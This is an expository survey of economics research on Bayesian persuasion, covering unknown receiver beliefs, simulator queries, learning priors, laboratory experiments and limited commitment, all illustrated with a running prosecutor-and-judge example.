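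The proof is based on the payoff each kind of judge gets from a scheme. All judges choose from the same set of possible reports, and the value of each report falls linearly as the threshold rises. Each judge picks the best report for her, so her payoff, plotted against her threshold, follows the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is always a convex curve. The curve must also lie between her payoffs with no evidence and with a perfect test. Kolotilin and colleagues show that for every convex curve between those limits, there is a single test that produces it. The curve also determines the sender's payoff, so the sender gains nothing by adding a questionnaire.

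With the two kinds of judge above, the prosecutor's best single test is the one aimed at the lenient judges. It produces 75 convictions from them and none from the strict judges, an average of 37.5. He would average 54 if he knew which kind of judge he faced.

The same research also covers states on a scale, such as the quality of a government. For many common distributions of thresholds, including a bell curve, the best policy reveals every state below some cut-off and lumps together the states above it. Kolotilin and colleagues apply this to a government that censors the media. Under certain conditions, the government does best by permitting all sufficiently loyal outlets and banning the rest, and it would choose the same outlets even if it could make each person follow only one. The equivalence breaks down when the receiver has more than two actions or her payoff isn't linear in the state,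 and the sender may then do better by asking the receiver.

### Planning for the worst case

A prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's beliefs can choose the policy that does best in the worst case. *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) summarizes three models of this kind.

In Kosterina's *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs* (2022), the sender has his own prior but knows only a range for the receiver's. Suppose the prosecutor thinks 30 defendants are guilty and knows that the judge's prior is between 0.20 and 0.30. He plans for the worst case, a judge whose prior is 0.20, so he orders the test that matches a quarter of the innocent. He expects 47.5 convictions wherever in the range her prior lies. The usual test would get him 60 if her prior were 0.30 and none if it were any lower.

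Hu and Weng's *Robust persuasion of a privately informed receiver* (2021) studies a sender who worries instead that the receiver has private evidence. Even a little such evidence can hurt him badly. Suppose a witness has convinced the judge that one defendant is guilty and has told her nothing about the other 99, of whom 29 are guilty. The blood-group test matches these 29 and also 30 innocent people. After a match, she therefore believes the defendant is guilty with probability 29/59, which is just under one half, so she convicts only one person instead of 60.

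A perfect test avoids this problem because no witness can change what the judge concludes from it. It always gives the prosecutor 30 convictions, and no other test guarantees as many. If a test matches k innocent people, a witness who confirms the guilt of slightly more than 30 − k people can leave everyone else who matches more likely innocent than guilty. In the worst case, the prosecutor loses one conviction for each innocent person he adds to the matched group.

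*Preparing for the worst but hoping for the best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) adds a second step. The sender first finds all the policies with the best guarantee, then picks the one that does best if his own guess about the situation is right. In the courtroom, if he can't rule out any private evidence, only the perfect test has the best guarantee, so he has no choice to make in the second step.

A prosecutor this cautious gives the judge the evidence she would have chosen for herself. He does so because he is unsure what she believes, not because she knows his motive, so hiding one's beliefs is a possible defense. If there was no witness, his caution leaves him with 30 convictions when he could have had 60.

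### Querying a simulator

A lenient judge can protect herself by claiming to be strict only if the prosecutor has to ask her how strict she is. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) study a sender who instead consults a simulator of the receiver. The simulator might be a machine-learning model that predicts her behavior, or it might represent market research. One of their examples is a startup that tests its pitch on small investors before approaching a large one.

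The sender may query the simulator up to K times. Each query describes a hypothetical information policy and one of its messages, and the simulator returns the action the receiver would take. For example, the prosecutor could ask whether this judge would convict after a match on a test that matches 3/7 of the innocent. After the last query, he commits to a real policy, which the judge sees, and the game continues as usual.

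Harris and colleagues assume that the receiver has two actions and that everything the sender doesn't know about her beliefs or payoffs can be summarized by her position on a single scale of skepticism. Whatever the message, a less skeptical receiver is at least as willing to act as a more skeptical one. The sender therefore learns from a query only whether she is above or below some cut-off, and must choose which cut-offs to test.

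If each query can depend on earlier answers, K queries can sort receivers into as many as 2^K groups, with 2^K − 1 cut-offs between them. Harris and colleagues prove that K such queries are exactly as useful to the sender as 2^K − 1 queries fixed in advance. Their algorithm therefore looks for the best set of 2^K − 1 cut-offs, by computing the sender's best policy for every range of types the queries might leave and building up from small ranges to large ones. The sender then asks about the middle cut-off first, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on.

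The best cut-offs don't usually halve the range. For the pool of judges with thresholds between 0 and 1, the best single question is whether the threshold is above 0.30, which gives the prosecutor 51 convictions on average instead of 45. With two questions, the best cut-offs are about 0.30, 0.45 and 0.67. He should ask about 0.45 first, then about 0.30 or 0.67 depending on the answer, for an average of 59.8 convictions. Starting with 0.30, the best single question, would give him at most 57.1.

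Harris and colleagues make the same point with four types and two queries. The sender should always start by separating the two most skeptical types from the two least skeptical, even if the first query gains him little by itself, because the second can then identify the type exactly.

Another of their examples has five types of receiver, who put the probability of the favorable state at 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 and act if a message raises it to at least one half. Most receivers are at 0.3 or below. Without queries, the sender does best with a policy just strong enough to convince the type at 0.2. He gives up on the type at 0.1, and his chance of getting the action is about 40 percent. One query that separates the top three types from the bottom two raises that chance to 48 percent. If he knew the type exactly, it would be 56 percent.

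The simulator needn't be perfect. Suppose the probability that it misplaces the receiver by more than a small share δ of the population is at most γ. The sender can then treat her as slightly more skeptical than the simulator's estimate implies, as the prosecutor did when he left a margin in his test. His payoff falls to roughly 1 − γ times what a perfect simulator would give him, minus an amount proportional to δ. Whether a language model could simulate a real person this well is an empirical question.

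Knowing about the queries does not change the receiver's best action, because she sees the policy and the message, and the history of queries adds no information about the state. A judge who learned that the prosecutor had tried 1,000 tests on a copy of her could still maximize her own expected score only by convicting the defendants who matched.

The algorithm gets within any chosen margin of the best possible payoff in a reasonable time, but only for queries about what the receiver would do. If the simulator can instead answer questions that divide the types in arbitrary ways, finding the best series of questions is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. With three or more actions, a single query can distinguish several types at once, and the natural extension of the algorithm becomes too slow. The sender also needs to know from the start how common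 each type is.

### Learning from her verdicts

A sender without a simulator can learn from what receivers do. In *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, Li and Lin (2025) study a sender who faces a long series of receivers, such as a dating platform that has just entered a new city. The local users know from experience how good a typical match is, but the platform doesn't. Li and Lin reject worst-case planning for such a sender because it can perform arbitrarily badly when the true prior isn't the worst one.

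Li and Lin's model has T rounds. In each round a new receiver arrives, the sender announces an information policy, and the receiver sees a message and takes the action that is best for her. All the receivers share the same correct prior. The sender knows their payoffs but not the prior, and he may never find out what the state was. Li and Lin measure his performance by regret, the total payoff he loses over the T rounds compared with a sender who knew the prior from the start.

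In the courtroom example, the prosecutor can search for the highest share of innocent people a test can match before judges stop convicting. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.30, that share is 3/7, or about 0.429, but the prosecutor doesn't know this. He starts with a test that matches half of innocent people and keeps using it until a defendant matches.

| Share of innocent matched | Verdict after a match | Highest workable share lies between |
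|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | acquit | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | convict | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | convict | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | acquit | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | convict | 0.40625 and 0.4375 |

After five verdicts, the prosecutor knows that the judges' prior is between 0.289 and 0.304. If he keeps using the last test that worked, he wins about 58 convictions per 100 defendants, against a maximum of 60.

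With more states, the sender uses a message that he sends in only two of them. The receiver's response shows how likely she thinks one state is relative to the other, and he repeats this until he can reconstruct her whole prior. He then takes the best policy for his estimate and adjusts it slightly, so that it would persuade a receiver with any prior close to the estimate. Li and Lin call this step robustification. Without it, a policy designed for almost the right prior can fail completely, as the prosecutor found.

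Each well-chosen test halves the remaining uncertainty, so the sender needs about log T tests to get his error down to 1/T. An error of that size adds only a constant amount to his regret over the remaining rounds. His total regret therefore grows in proportion to log T, and Li and Lin prove that no method can do better in general.

When the receiver has only two actions, the sender can learn much faster. If the prosecutor aims too high, he loses every conviction the test could have produced, but if he aims a little too low, he loses very little. He should therefore start from a test that he knows will work, raise the share in small steps until a judge refuses to convict, then go back one step and start again with much smaller steps. The width of the range he still has to search shrinks from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.125, 0.006 and 0.00001. He loses no more than a fixed amount in each stage, and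 the number of stages grows only with log log T. Li and Lin show that no method using two messages can improve on this rate. The problem closely resembles that of a shop looking for the highest price its customers will pay.

Zu and colleagues studied a sender who learns the prior by observing past states, as the prosecutor would if he found out afterward who was guilty. The receivers don't know the prior either. The sender keeps a set of priors that fit what he has seen and makes only recommendations that would be persuasive under all of them. His regret grows roughly with the square root of T, and they prove that no persuasive method can make it grow more slowly than that.

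Over a million rounds, the square root of T is 1,000, log T is about 20 (in base 2) and log log T is about 4, though the actual regret also depends on constants. Learning from actions is faster because Li and Lin's receivers already know the prior. A sender who estimates the prior from past cases needs four times as many cases to halve the error. Each verdict, however, gives the sender direct evidence of what the judge believes and can halve the range of beliefs she might hold. This advantage disappears if the judge knows as little about the prior as the sender does.

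Learning is harder when the receiver faces a chain of linked decisions, each depending on chance events. In *Sequential Information Design*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) prove that in this setting, a sender who starts without knowing the prior can't guarantee that his recommendations are worth following in every round. They instead give methods in which the receiver's average loss from following the recommendations shrinks toward zero.

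Li and Lin's sender can also trust the actions he sees, because each receiver acts once and has no reason to mislead him. A judge who expected to face the same prosecutor for years might acquit someone she would rather convict, so that he overestimates her skepticism and orders better tests. Li and Lin leave open whether a sender can still learn the beliefs of a receiver who plans ahead like this.

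## 2017–2022: laboratory tests with people

Laboratory experiments support the theory's main ideas better than its numerical predictions. Many participants in the prosecutor's role learn to slant the evidence, and most in the judge's role respond to how strong it is. But receivers' thresholds for acting vary widely, and some senders never use their power to commit.

### One red ball and two blue

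In Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, 384 students at New York University played a game that covers cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and commitment. A ball comes out of an urn that holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses its color. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's color. This is the courtroom example with red for guilty and a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.30.

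Each round has three stages. In the commitment stage, the sender uses sliders to set how often he will send "red", "blue" or no message for each color of ball. In the revision stage, he learns the ball's color and can change his plan for that color. In the guessing stage, the receiver sees the original plan but not the revision, and states what she would guess after each possible message. The message follows the original plan with a probability that both players know (20, 80 or 100 percent), and otherwise follows the revised plan.

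In half the sessions, senders could send any message about any ball. In the other half, the software stopped them from calling a blue ball red or a red ball blue, but they could stay silent. Each student played one version for 25 paid rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each time. The main results come from the last ten rounds.

If the original plan always counts and lies are possible, the sender should say "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. After a "red" message, the receiver believes the ball is equally likely to be red or blue. She guesses red whenever she gets this message, which is in two rounds out of three. If lies are impossible, the sender can get the same result by staying silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. He hides the red balls, even though they are good news for him, because if he announced them, she would infer from his silence that the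 ball was blue.

At 20 percent commitment, the original plan is too weak to matter. In theory, a sender who can lie then conveys nothing, and one who can't lie reveals everything, through the unraveling that Milgrom described. More commitment should therefore lead senders to reveal more when they can lie and less when they can't.

### How informative the senders were

Fréchette and colleagues kept receivers' mistakes out of the measurement by calculating what a perfectly rational receiver would have guessed, then correlating those guesses with the color of the ball. A score of 0 means the sender gave this receiver no information she could use, and 1 means she would always have guessed correctly.

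| Chance that the original plan counts | Lies possible: theory | Lies possible: observed | Lies impossible: theory | Lies impossible: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both sets of scores moved in the direction the theory predicts, but by less than it predicts. As commitment rose from 20 to 100 percent, the score rose by 68 percent of the predicted amount when senders could lie and fell by 26 percent of the predicted amount when they couldn't. Under full commitment, senders who couldn't lie were more than twice as informative as those who could, although the theory predicts the same score for both.

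At 80 percent commitment, when senders could lie, their original plans scored 0.43 and their revised plans 0.02, so they promised some honesty and dropped it once they had seen the ball. When senders could not lie, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because those who had planned to hide some red balls announced them after all.

Some senders seem to misunderstand the purpose of commitment. When lies were possible, in 30 percent of the choices the sender planned to say "red" whatever the ball's color, and kept to that plan when he could revise it. A receiver learns nothing from such a plan and should guess blue every time. Another 46 percent of the choices were close to the theory, with an average score of 0.51. When lies were impossible, in 33 percent of the choices the sender announced red balls and stayed silent about blue ones in both stages, and only 23 percent of the choices were close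 to the theory.

Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, because these senders behave as if they had no power to commit. This behavior lowers the scores when lies are possible and raises them when they aren't, which fits the gap in the table. A dislike of lying doesn't fit the gap, since it would make senders more informative when lies are possible. The experiment can't show whether the senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged the receivers.

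Commitment blindness hurts the sender in both versions. If he can lie, a rational receiver ignores him and he earns nothing. If he can't lie, the receiver is always right, and the sender wins one round in three instead of two in three.

Senders who lie even slightly too often can fail to persuade a rational receiver. In early results from 2017, senders with full commitment who could lie said "red" for 74 percent of red balls and 44 percent of blue ones on average. If every sender had used that average plan, a perfect reasoner who received a "red" message would have been 46 percent sure the ball was red, and would have guessed blue.

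### How the receivers responded

Receivers understood that a plan matters only if it binds the sender. When senders could lie and the original plan always counted, receivers who saw a "red" message guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the plan implied a probability of red above one half than if it implied one below. The difference was 6 points when the plan counted only 20 percent of the time.

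But receivers did not switch sharply at one half. In a simpler version with 70 more students, two messages and full commitment, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence put the chance of red at one half or more, and 11 percent of the time when it didn't. The name of the message also swayed them, although it should make no difference once receivers know the plan. When the evidence favored red, they guessed red after 62 percent of "red" messages but only 38 percent of "blue" ones. Some receivers guessed blue even when the evidence proved that the ball was red.

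Most individuals were more consistent than these averages suggest. For 89 percent of receivers, a single personal threshold accounted for more than 80 percent of their guesses. About a quarter had thresholds within 5 percentage points of the one perfect reasoning would produce. The rest included skeptics, who wanted more evidence than they needed, and gullible people, who wanted less.

A sender facing such a mixed group is like the prosecutor who doesn't know which judge he will get. His payoff changes gradually with the evidence, and a plan that leaves a perfect reasoner exactly undecided persuades none of the skeptics. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the best plan against the actual receivers would have scored 0.60 instead of 0.50. A fully honest plan still earned less than the best slanted one, and an uninformative plan earned least.

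Senders also made their evidence more accurate when receivers became harder to persuade, though not as accurate as it should have been in theory. In a version with 72 students, a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents while a correct guess of blue still paid $2, which raised the threshold to 3/4. Fréchette and colleagues measured accuracy as the difference between the average belief the evidence would justify when the ball was red and the average when it was blue. This difference grew from 0.30 to 0.42, whereas in theory it should have grown from 0.25 to 0.63.

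### Do people act when they are exactly undecided?

The prosecutor's best test leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly one half, where she is indifferent and by convention convicts. In theory the convention hardly matters, because the prosecutor can make the evidence slightly stronger so that she strictly prefers to convict. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) prove in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that in finite models the sender's equilibrium payoff doesn't depend on how ties are broken, as long as every action that is ever best for the receiver is strictly best at some belief.

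A sender with only a few possible tests can't make such a small adjustment. In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) gave senders two red cards and three blue ones to put into red or blue envelopes. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes and the color of one drawn at random, then guessed the color of the card inside. The sender earned money if the receiver guessed red.

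Suppose the sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes. A red envelope is equally likely to hold either color, and if the receiver always guesses red on even odds, he wins 80 percent of the time. If he puts only one blue card in with the red ones, a red envelope holds a red card two times out of three, and he wins 60 percent of the time. The riskier plan is better only if she guesses red on even odds more than 75 percent of the time.

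Receivers acted on even odds about 60 percent of the time, according to Lu's (2017) workshop discussion of the experiment. The sender therefore wins only 48 percent of the time with the riskier plan and does better with the more accurate one. The more accurate plan also helps the receiver, who is right about four cards in five instead of three. Her reluctance to act on even odds reduces the sender's potential winnings by a quarter, and she gets all the benefit of the better evidence.

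In other respects, receivers behaved as the theory predicts in 91 percent of rounds. Senders had to learn which plan was best. In a pilot with six possible plans, they seemed to choose at random. In the main sessions, 84 students played 80 paid rounds with four possible plans and could see what each plan had earned so far. The share of senders choosing the best plan rose from about a third to about 70 percent. Lu notes that roughly half of the senders settled on the best plan, a quarter settled on a worse one, and a quarter never settled.

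*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) gave receivers the same prior as the judge, using three red balls and seven blue ones. Senders chose between a perfect detector, no detector, and a noisy one that reports "red" for every red ball and for 20 percent of blue ones. A "red" report from the noisy detector leaves the receiver 68 percent sure the ball is red, well above her threshold. Senders chose the noisy detector 66 percent of the time, and receivers followed its "red" reports 86 percent of the time.

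Even with that much resistance, honesty was not the sender's better choice. Given how often receivers followed each report, a sender would win about 39 rounds in 100 with the noisy detector and about 30 with the perfect one. If receivers had never made a mistake, the sender would have won 44 with the noisy detector.

People may also resist because they think the sender is being unfair. Au and Li (2018) ran an experiment in which, according to Wu and Ye, receivers responded less to the evidence than the theory predicts. Au and Li explain this as reciprocity, in which a receiver regards a sender who provides too little information as unkind and punishes him by ignoring his advice. Receivers known to do this would push senders to provide better evidence, much as a higher threshold would.

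Receivers seem more willing to accept a poor deal when it comes as information than as money. In Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), *Incentives or Persuasion?*, a sender tried to influence a receiver's choice either by paying for it or by designing the information the receiver got. Senders did better with information, although the theory treats the two methods as parallel, and receivers demanded more when the offer was money.

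Wu and Ye also added a second sender, who wanted the receiver to guess blue and moved after seeing the first sender's detector and report. The receivers' share of correct guesses rose from 86 to 93 percent. In theory the first sender should have switched to the perfect detector, because the second sender can easily counter a noisy one. Most first senders didn't switch, and 73 percent of the gain in information came from the second sender's own evidence. Second senders and receivers made enough mistakes that first senders earned about as much with the noisy detector as with the perfect one.

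### Too much trust in words and silence

The departures described so far mostly hurt the sender. When he has little or no commitment, receivers' mistakes are more likely to help him. In the urn game with 20 percent commitment and lies possible, a "red" message should persuade nobody, but in the 2017 results receivers guessed red after about 37 percent of such messages. Fréchette and colleagues found that every receiver in this version who departed from perfect reasoning was gullible rather than skeptical. Earlier cheap-talk experiments, including one by Cai and Wang (2006), also found that receivers trusted senders too much, although senders told the truth more often than the theory predicts.

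One possible reason for that honesty is that senders overrate the truth as a means of persuasion. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had senders record true and false video messages about news events. The senders mistakenly expected people to believe their true messages more than their false ones. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade, even if they could earn more by lying, but most lied for the extra money when they had a different task. The senders' mistake gives receivers some protection, though senders might correct it with experience.

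A similar problem arises when senders can't lie but can stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin found that receivers were not skeptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing. Fréchette and colleagues add that this leads senders to disclose less than the theory predicts. Suppose, in the example of ten sellers with qualities from 1 to 10, that buyers pay 3 for a product whose seller stays silent, although they should pay 1. The sellers with qualities 1 and 2 then gain by staying silent, so the unraveling stops before it reaches them, and buyers pay 3 for products worth 1.5 on average.

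Field studies of nutrition labels by Mathios (2000) and of restaurant hygiene grades by Jin and Leslie (2003) found that disclosure did not fully unravel outside the laboratory either. In a disclosure experiment that Wu and Ye describe, Sheth (2019) found that competition between senders increased disclosure and improved receivers' results, but hardly changed what receivers inferred from silence.

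Receivers in the urn game had no special difficulty with silence under full commitment. They responded to it much as they responded to the word "red", allowing for the different beliefs the two should produce. This may be because they could see the sender's plan, whereas a buyer facing a silent seller has to work out for herself which sellers would keep quiet.

Selective evidence also works better on people than theory predicts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment on strategic sample selection, in which a researcher with private information can choose a favorable sample to win an evaluator's approval. In theory, being able to choose the sample sometimes hurts the researcher, because an evaluator who expects manipulation becomes harder to convince, but in the laboratory the researcher always gained from it.

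### A judge who misreads the evidence

A sender can still plan around a receiver's mistakes. Fréchette and colleagues point to work by de Clippel and Zhang on how well the 2011 results hold up when the receiver doesn't follow Bayes' rule. If she always distorts the correct belief in the same way, the prosecutor can still plot his payoff against the correct belief and take the concave closure. The distortion only changes how high the correct belief must be for her to convict.

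Suppose one judge overreacts and treats each match as two independent matches. Another underreacts and needs two independent matches to move as far as she should after one. Both initially put the probability of the defendant's guilt at 0.30 and convict if it reaches 0.5, and the prosecutor knows how each judge reasons. His best test still matches every guilty defendant, but the share of innocent defendants it matches depends on the judge.

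| Judge | Innocent people matched | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts | 18% | 43 | 87 |
| Reasons correctly | 43% | 60 | 70 |
| Overreacts | 65% | 76 | 54 |

Overreaction helps the prosecutor and leaves the judge with fewer than the 70 correct verdicts she would have reached without any evidence. Underreaction protects her because the prosecutor has to order a better test to persuade her, but only if he knows that she underreacts. If he ordered his usual test, she would acquit everyone and get 70 verdicts right.

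### Supplying the interpretation afterward

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who offers a way to interpret facts that everyone already has. Unlike the senders discussed so far, he doesn't control which evidence exists or which evidence the receiver sees.

In one example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. She assumes that all the entrepreneur's startups, including the next one, have the same chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before she saw the record. By Bayes' rule, she puts the next startup's chance of success at 4/7, or 57 percent. A persuader tells her that the entrepreneur has changed and that only the last three startups count. If she accepts this, her estimate rises to 4/5, or 80 percent.

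Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she accepts whichever explanation makes the known facts more likely. Under her original view, the chance of exactly this record is

∫ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 0.017

where θ is the chance of success and the integral runs from 0 to 1. Under the persuader's story, it is the chance of two failures times the chance of three successes with a fresh θ, or 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 0.083. His story fits five times better, so she adopts it, even if her original view was right.

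Unlike the prosecutor, this persuader can raise the receiver's average belief. Suppose the entrepreneur has only two past startups, and the persuader may claim that only the second counts. If the first failed and the second succeeded, the claim fits the record better than the investor's original view does (1/4 against 1/6) and raises her estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. With any other record, she would accept no story more favorable than her original view. A failure followed by a success occurs one time in six, so her estimate averages about 0.53, up from 0.50 at the start.

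He also doesn't need to commit to anything, because he sees the facts first and then chooses a story that fits them. The investor's mistake is to judge the story only by its fit and ignore that it was chosen after the facts were known. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that such persuasion can make receivers worse off on average, which free evidence can't do to a judge who reasons correctly and knows the policy behind it.

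The need to fit the facts puts some limits on persuasion. A persuader can't convince anyone that a single successful free throw marks the next basketball star, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. In general, the better a story explains the facts, given what the receiver already believed, the less it can change her mind. Receivers are easiest to persuade when their own view explains the facts badly, which often happens when outcomes are largely random, as in financial markets.

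Some familiar remedies work poorly here. More data can help the persuader, since a longer record gives him more places to claim that things changed. Hearing the true explanation may not help the receiver, because a false one can fit the data better. Competing persuaders push each other toward explanations that fit the past too closely. These explanations make the facts look unsurprising, so the receiver learns too little from them and stays near her prior.

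The results depend on strong assumptions, especially that receivers don't come up with explanations of their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who demand a better-fitting story from a biased persuader, and find that their main conclusions still hold. A persuader does better if he can speak to each receiver in private, because how well a story fits depends on what the listener already believed. He may be able to win over two investors by telling each a different story when no single public story would convince both.

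## 2020–2025: persuasion when the sender cannot fully bind itself

The prosecutor wins 60 convictions only because the judge can rely on the laboratory's report. The main objection to the 2011 theorem is that few real senders have to keep to a policy they announce. Economists have since worked out how much of the result still holds when the sender can fake some reports, hide some tests or secretly change his policy.

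### Senders who are bound

Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that the assumption is strong, but they list settings where it roughly holds, including some that involve legal duties. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will report the rest voluntarily, so all the evidence should come out. The ruling doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because it also makes him report a witness who comes forward unexpectedly, and he can't design what that witness knows.

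Other senders bind themselves through published rules. A school will learn how good its students are, but it can fix a coarse grading scale in advance. A drug company must submit a trial's design to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beforehand, and departing from the design invalidates the study. Sometimes the receiver watches the test herself, as when a soft drink maker runs a public taste test.

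Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender does just as well without a duty to report, provided the receiver knows which test he chose and he can't forge the result. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor ordered the blood-group test, but the prosecutor can withhold results. He shows her the 60 matches and still gets 60 convictions. She treats silence as a failed match, as she did with the closed files. A second test wouldn't help him, since a match already secures a conviction and a failed match proves innocence.

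The judge must still know which tests took place, but receivers often don't. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a review of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the FDA in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for only about 41 percent of the trials. The paper also cites the painkiller Vioxx, whose manufacturer, Merck, delayed releasing data from later trials that linked the drug to heart problems.

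### When some reports are fake

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who is bound only some of the time. In the courtroom version, the prosecutor announces a test, which the laboratory runs honestly with probability χ (chi). Otherwise, the prosecutor learns whether the defendant is guilty and dictates the result. The judge knows χ but can't tell whether the result was dictated. The model reduces to the 2011 model when χ is 1 and to cheap talk when χ is 0.

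When he can dictate the result, he always says "guilty". Suppose the honest test matches every guilty defendant and a share x of the innocent. All 30 guilty defendants then get a "guilty" report, and the judge will convict on it only if no more than 30 innocent defendants get one too:

70 × [(1 − χ) + χx] ≤ 30, which gives x ≤ 1 − 4/(7χ)

The first term in the brackets is the share of innocent defendants with faked reports, and the second is the share that the honest test matches. As χ falls, faked reports fill more of the 30 places, so the honest test has to match fewer innocent people.

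| Chance the report is honest | Share of innocent the honest test matches | Innocent people matched honestly | Innocent people with faked matches | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 90% | 37% | 23 | 7 | 60 |
| 80% | 29% | 16 | 14 | 60 |
| 57% (4/7) | 0% | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The prosecutor loses nothing as long as χ is at least 4/7. At 4/7, the honest test has to be perfect, and below that he gets no convictions. A more elaborate test wouldn't help him because, as with cheap talk, he would dictate only the messages most likely to lead to a conviction. More than 30 innocent defendants would get those messages, too many for the judge to convict on any of them.

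The general theorem gives the same cut-off. Let k be the chance that the sender gets less than his best outcome, and let γ(ω) be the receiver's average probability for state ω after the messages that do get him his best outcome. Lipnowski and colleagues show that every state must satisfy

(1 − k) × γ(ω) ≥ (1 − χ) × μ₀(ω)

where μ₀(ω) is the prior. The right side is the share of all cases in which the state is ω and the sender dictates the message. He always dictates one of his best messages, so these cases must fit within the left side, the share in which the state is ω and he gets his best outcome. For innocence in the courtroom, this means 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ (1 − χ) × 0.7, so χ must be at least 4/7. For guilt, the condition holds at any χ.

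By the same calculation, the cut-off in Fréchette and colleagues' urn game is one half, so their sessions with 20 and 80 percent commitment fall on either side of it.

A stricter judge, who convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.95, tolerates much less faking. She accepts fewer than two innocent people among those she convicts, so the laboratory has to be honest almost 98 percent of the time.

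Lipnowski and colleagues find that such sudden collapses are common. One occurs at some prior and level of credibility unless a receiver who knew the state would always choose the sender's favorite action. But a collapse rarely starts at full credibility. A sender who is almost completely bound gets almost as much as a fully bound one, as long as the receiver will take his favorite action while still thinking every state possible. The judge meets this condition at any threshold below 1, because she convicts people who may be innocent.

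In every row of the table, the judge gets 70 verdicts right, so a less credible laboratory neither helps nor harms her. A receiver with more options can gain when the sender is less credible. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 75 percent, 0 if it thinks the chance is below 25 percent, and 1 in between.

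If the bank is always honest, the leader's best report is right three times in four. It leaves the firm's belief at 75 or 25 percent, and the firm invests 1.5 on average. The firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report. If the bank is honest only two times in three, the firm won't invest 2 based on that report, so the leader commissions a perfectly accurate one. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's profit rises to 0.33. If the bank is honest less often than that, the leader can't raise investment above 1.

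The firm gains because the leader was withholding information. When a fully honest bank reported "bad," there was still a 25 percent chance that the economy was good. A weaker bank has to make its "bad" reports more informative to keep its "good" reports believable. The prosecutor can't do the same, because his "innocent" reports already prove innocence.

### Judging a sender by his totals

People often can't see how a sender produces his messages but can see how often he sends each one. Universities publish grade distributions, for example, and outsiders can count a rating agency's scores. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) considers a sender who can secretly depart from his policy as long as these frequencies stay the same.

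The prosecutor gains nothing by reassigning a match from a guilty defendant to an innocent one, because he would still have 60 matches and 60 convictions. Lin and Liu prove that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state never gains by departing from any policy without changing the totals, so published totals can replace full commitment for him.

Lin and Liu also give an example with the judge's numbers in which totals are useless. A dealer has 100 used cars, of which 30 are good. A customer buys if a car is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 for each car he sells and 1 for each good car he keeps. If he could commit, he would pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the 70 bad ones, sell 60 and earn 120. But he can secretly fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. The totals stay the same, and he now earns 150. Customers who foresee this ignore his ratings,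 and Lin and Liu show that no policy lets him sell any cars.

A school that wants all its students hired, but cares more about placing able ones, has the opposite incentive from the dealer. If it swapped grades between able and weak students, fewer able ones would be hired, so it can keep to the same policy without being bound. The prosecutor values all convictions equally, so he would neither gain nor lose by a swap. If he even slightly preferred convicting innocent people over guilty ones, his promise would fail as the dealer's does.

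Checking the dealer's accuracy as well as his totals would expose him. In *Persuasion for the long run*, Best and Quigley study a sender who talks to one receiver after another and is credible only because he wants to keep a good public record. If receivers see all the feedback on his past messages, persuasion often requires punishments along the way that reduce payoffs, even when his accuracy is perfectly monitored. If they see only coarse summary statistics, as is common online, he can do as well as he would with full commitment.

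### Experiments in private

A sender may also be honest about the results he shows but hide how many he has. The prosecutor in the earlier example, who sometimes ran a second test, used a test of fixed quality. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (first circulated in November 2025), Arieli and Stewart (2026) let him design the tests too. He runs them in private and shows the judge whichever results he likes, along with the design of the test behind each one. He can't forge results, but the judge doesn't know how many tests he was able to run.

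They prove that the sender can still obtain his full commitment payoff under two conditions. He must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have a "punishing" response. A punishing response is an action, or a random mix of actions, that is best for her under some belief. In every state, the sender must like it no better than anything she does under the best policy. For the prosecutor, acquittal is such a response. One always exists when the sender wants the same thing in every state.

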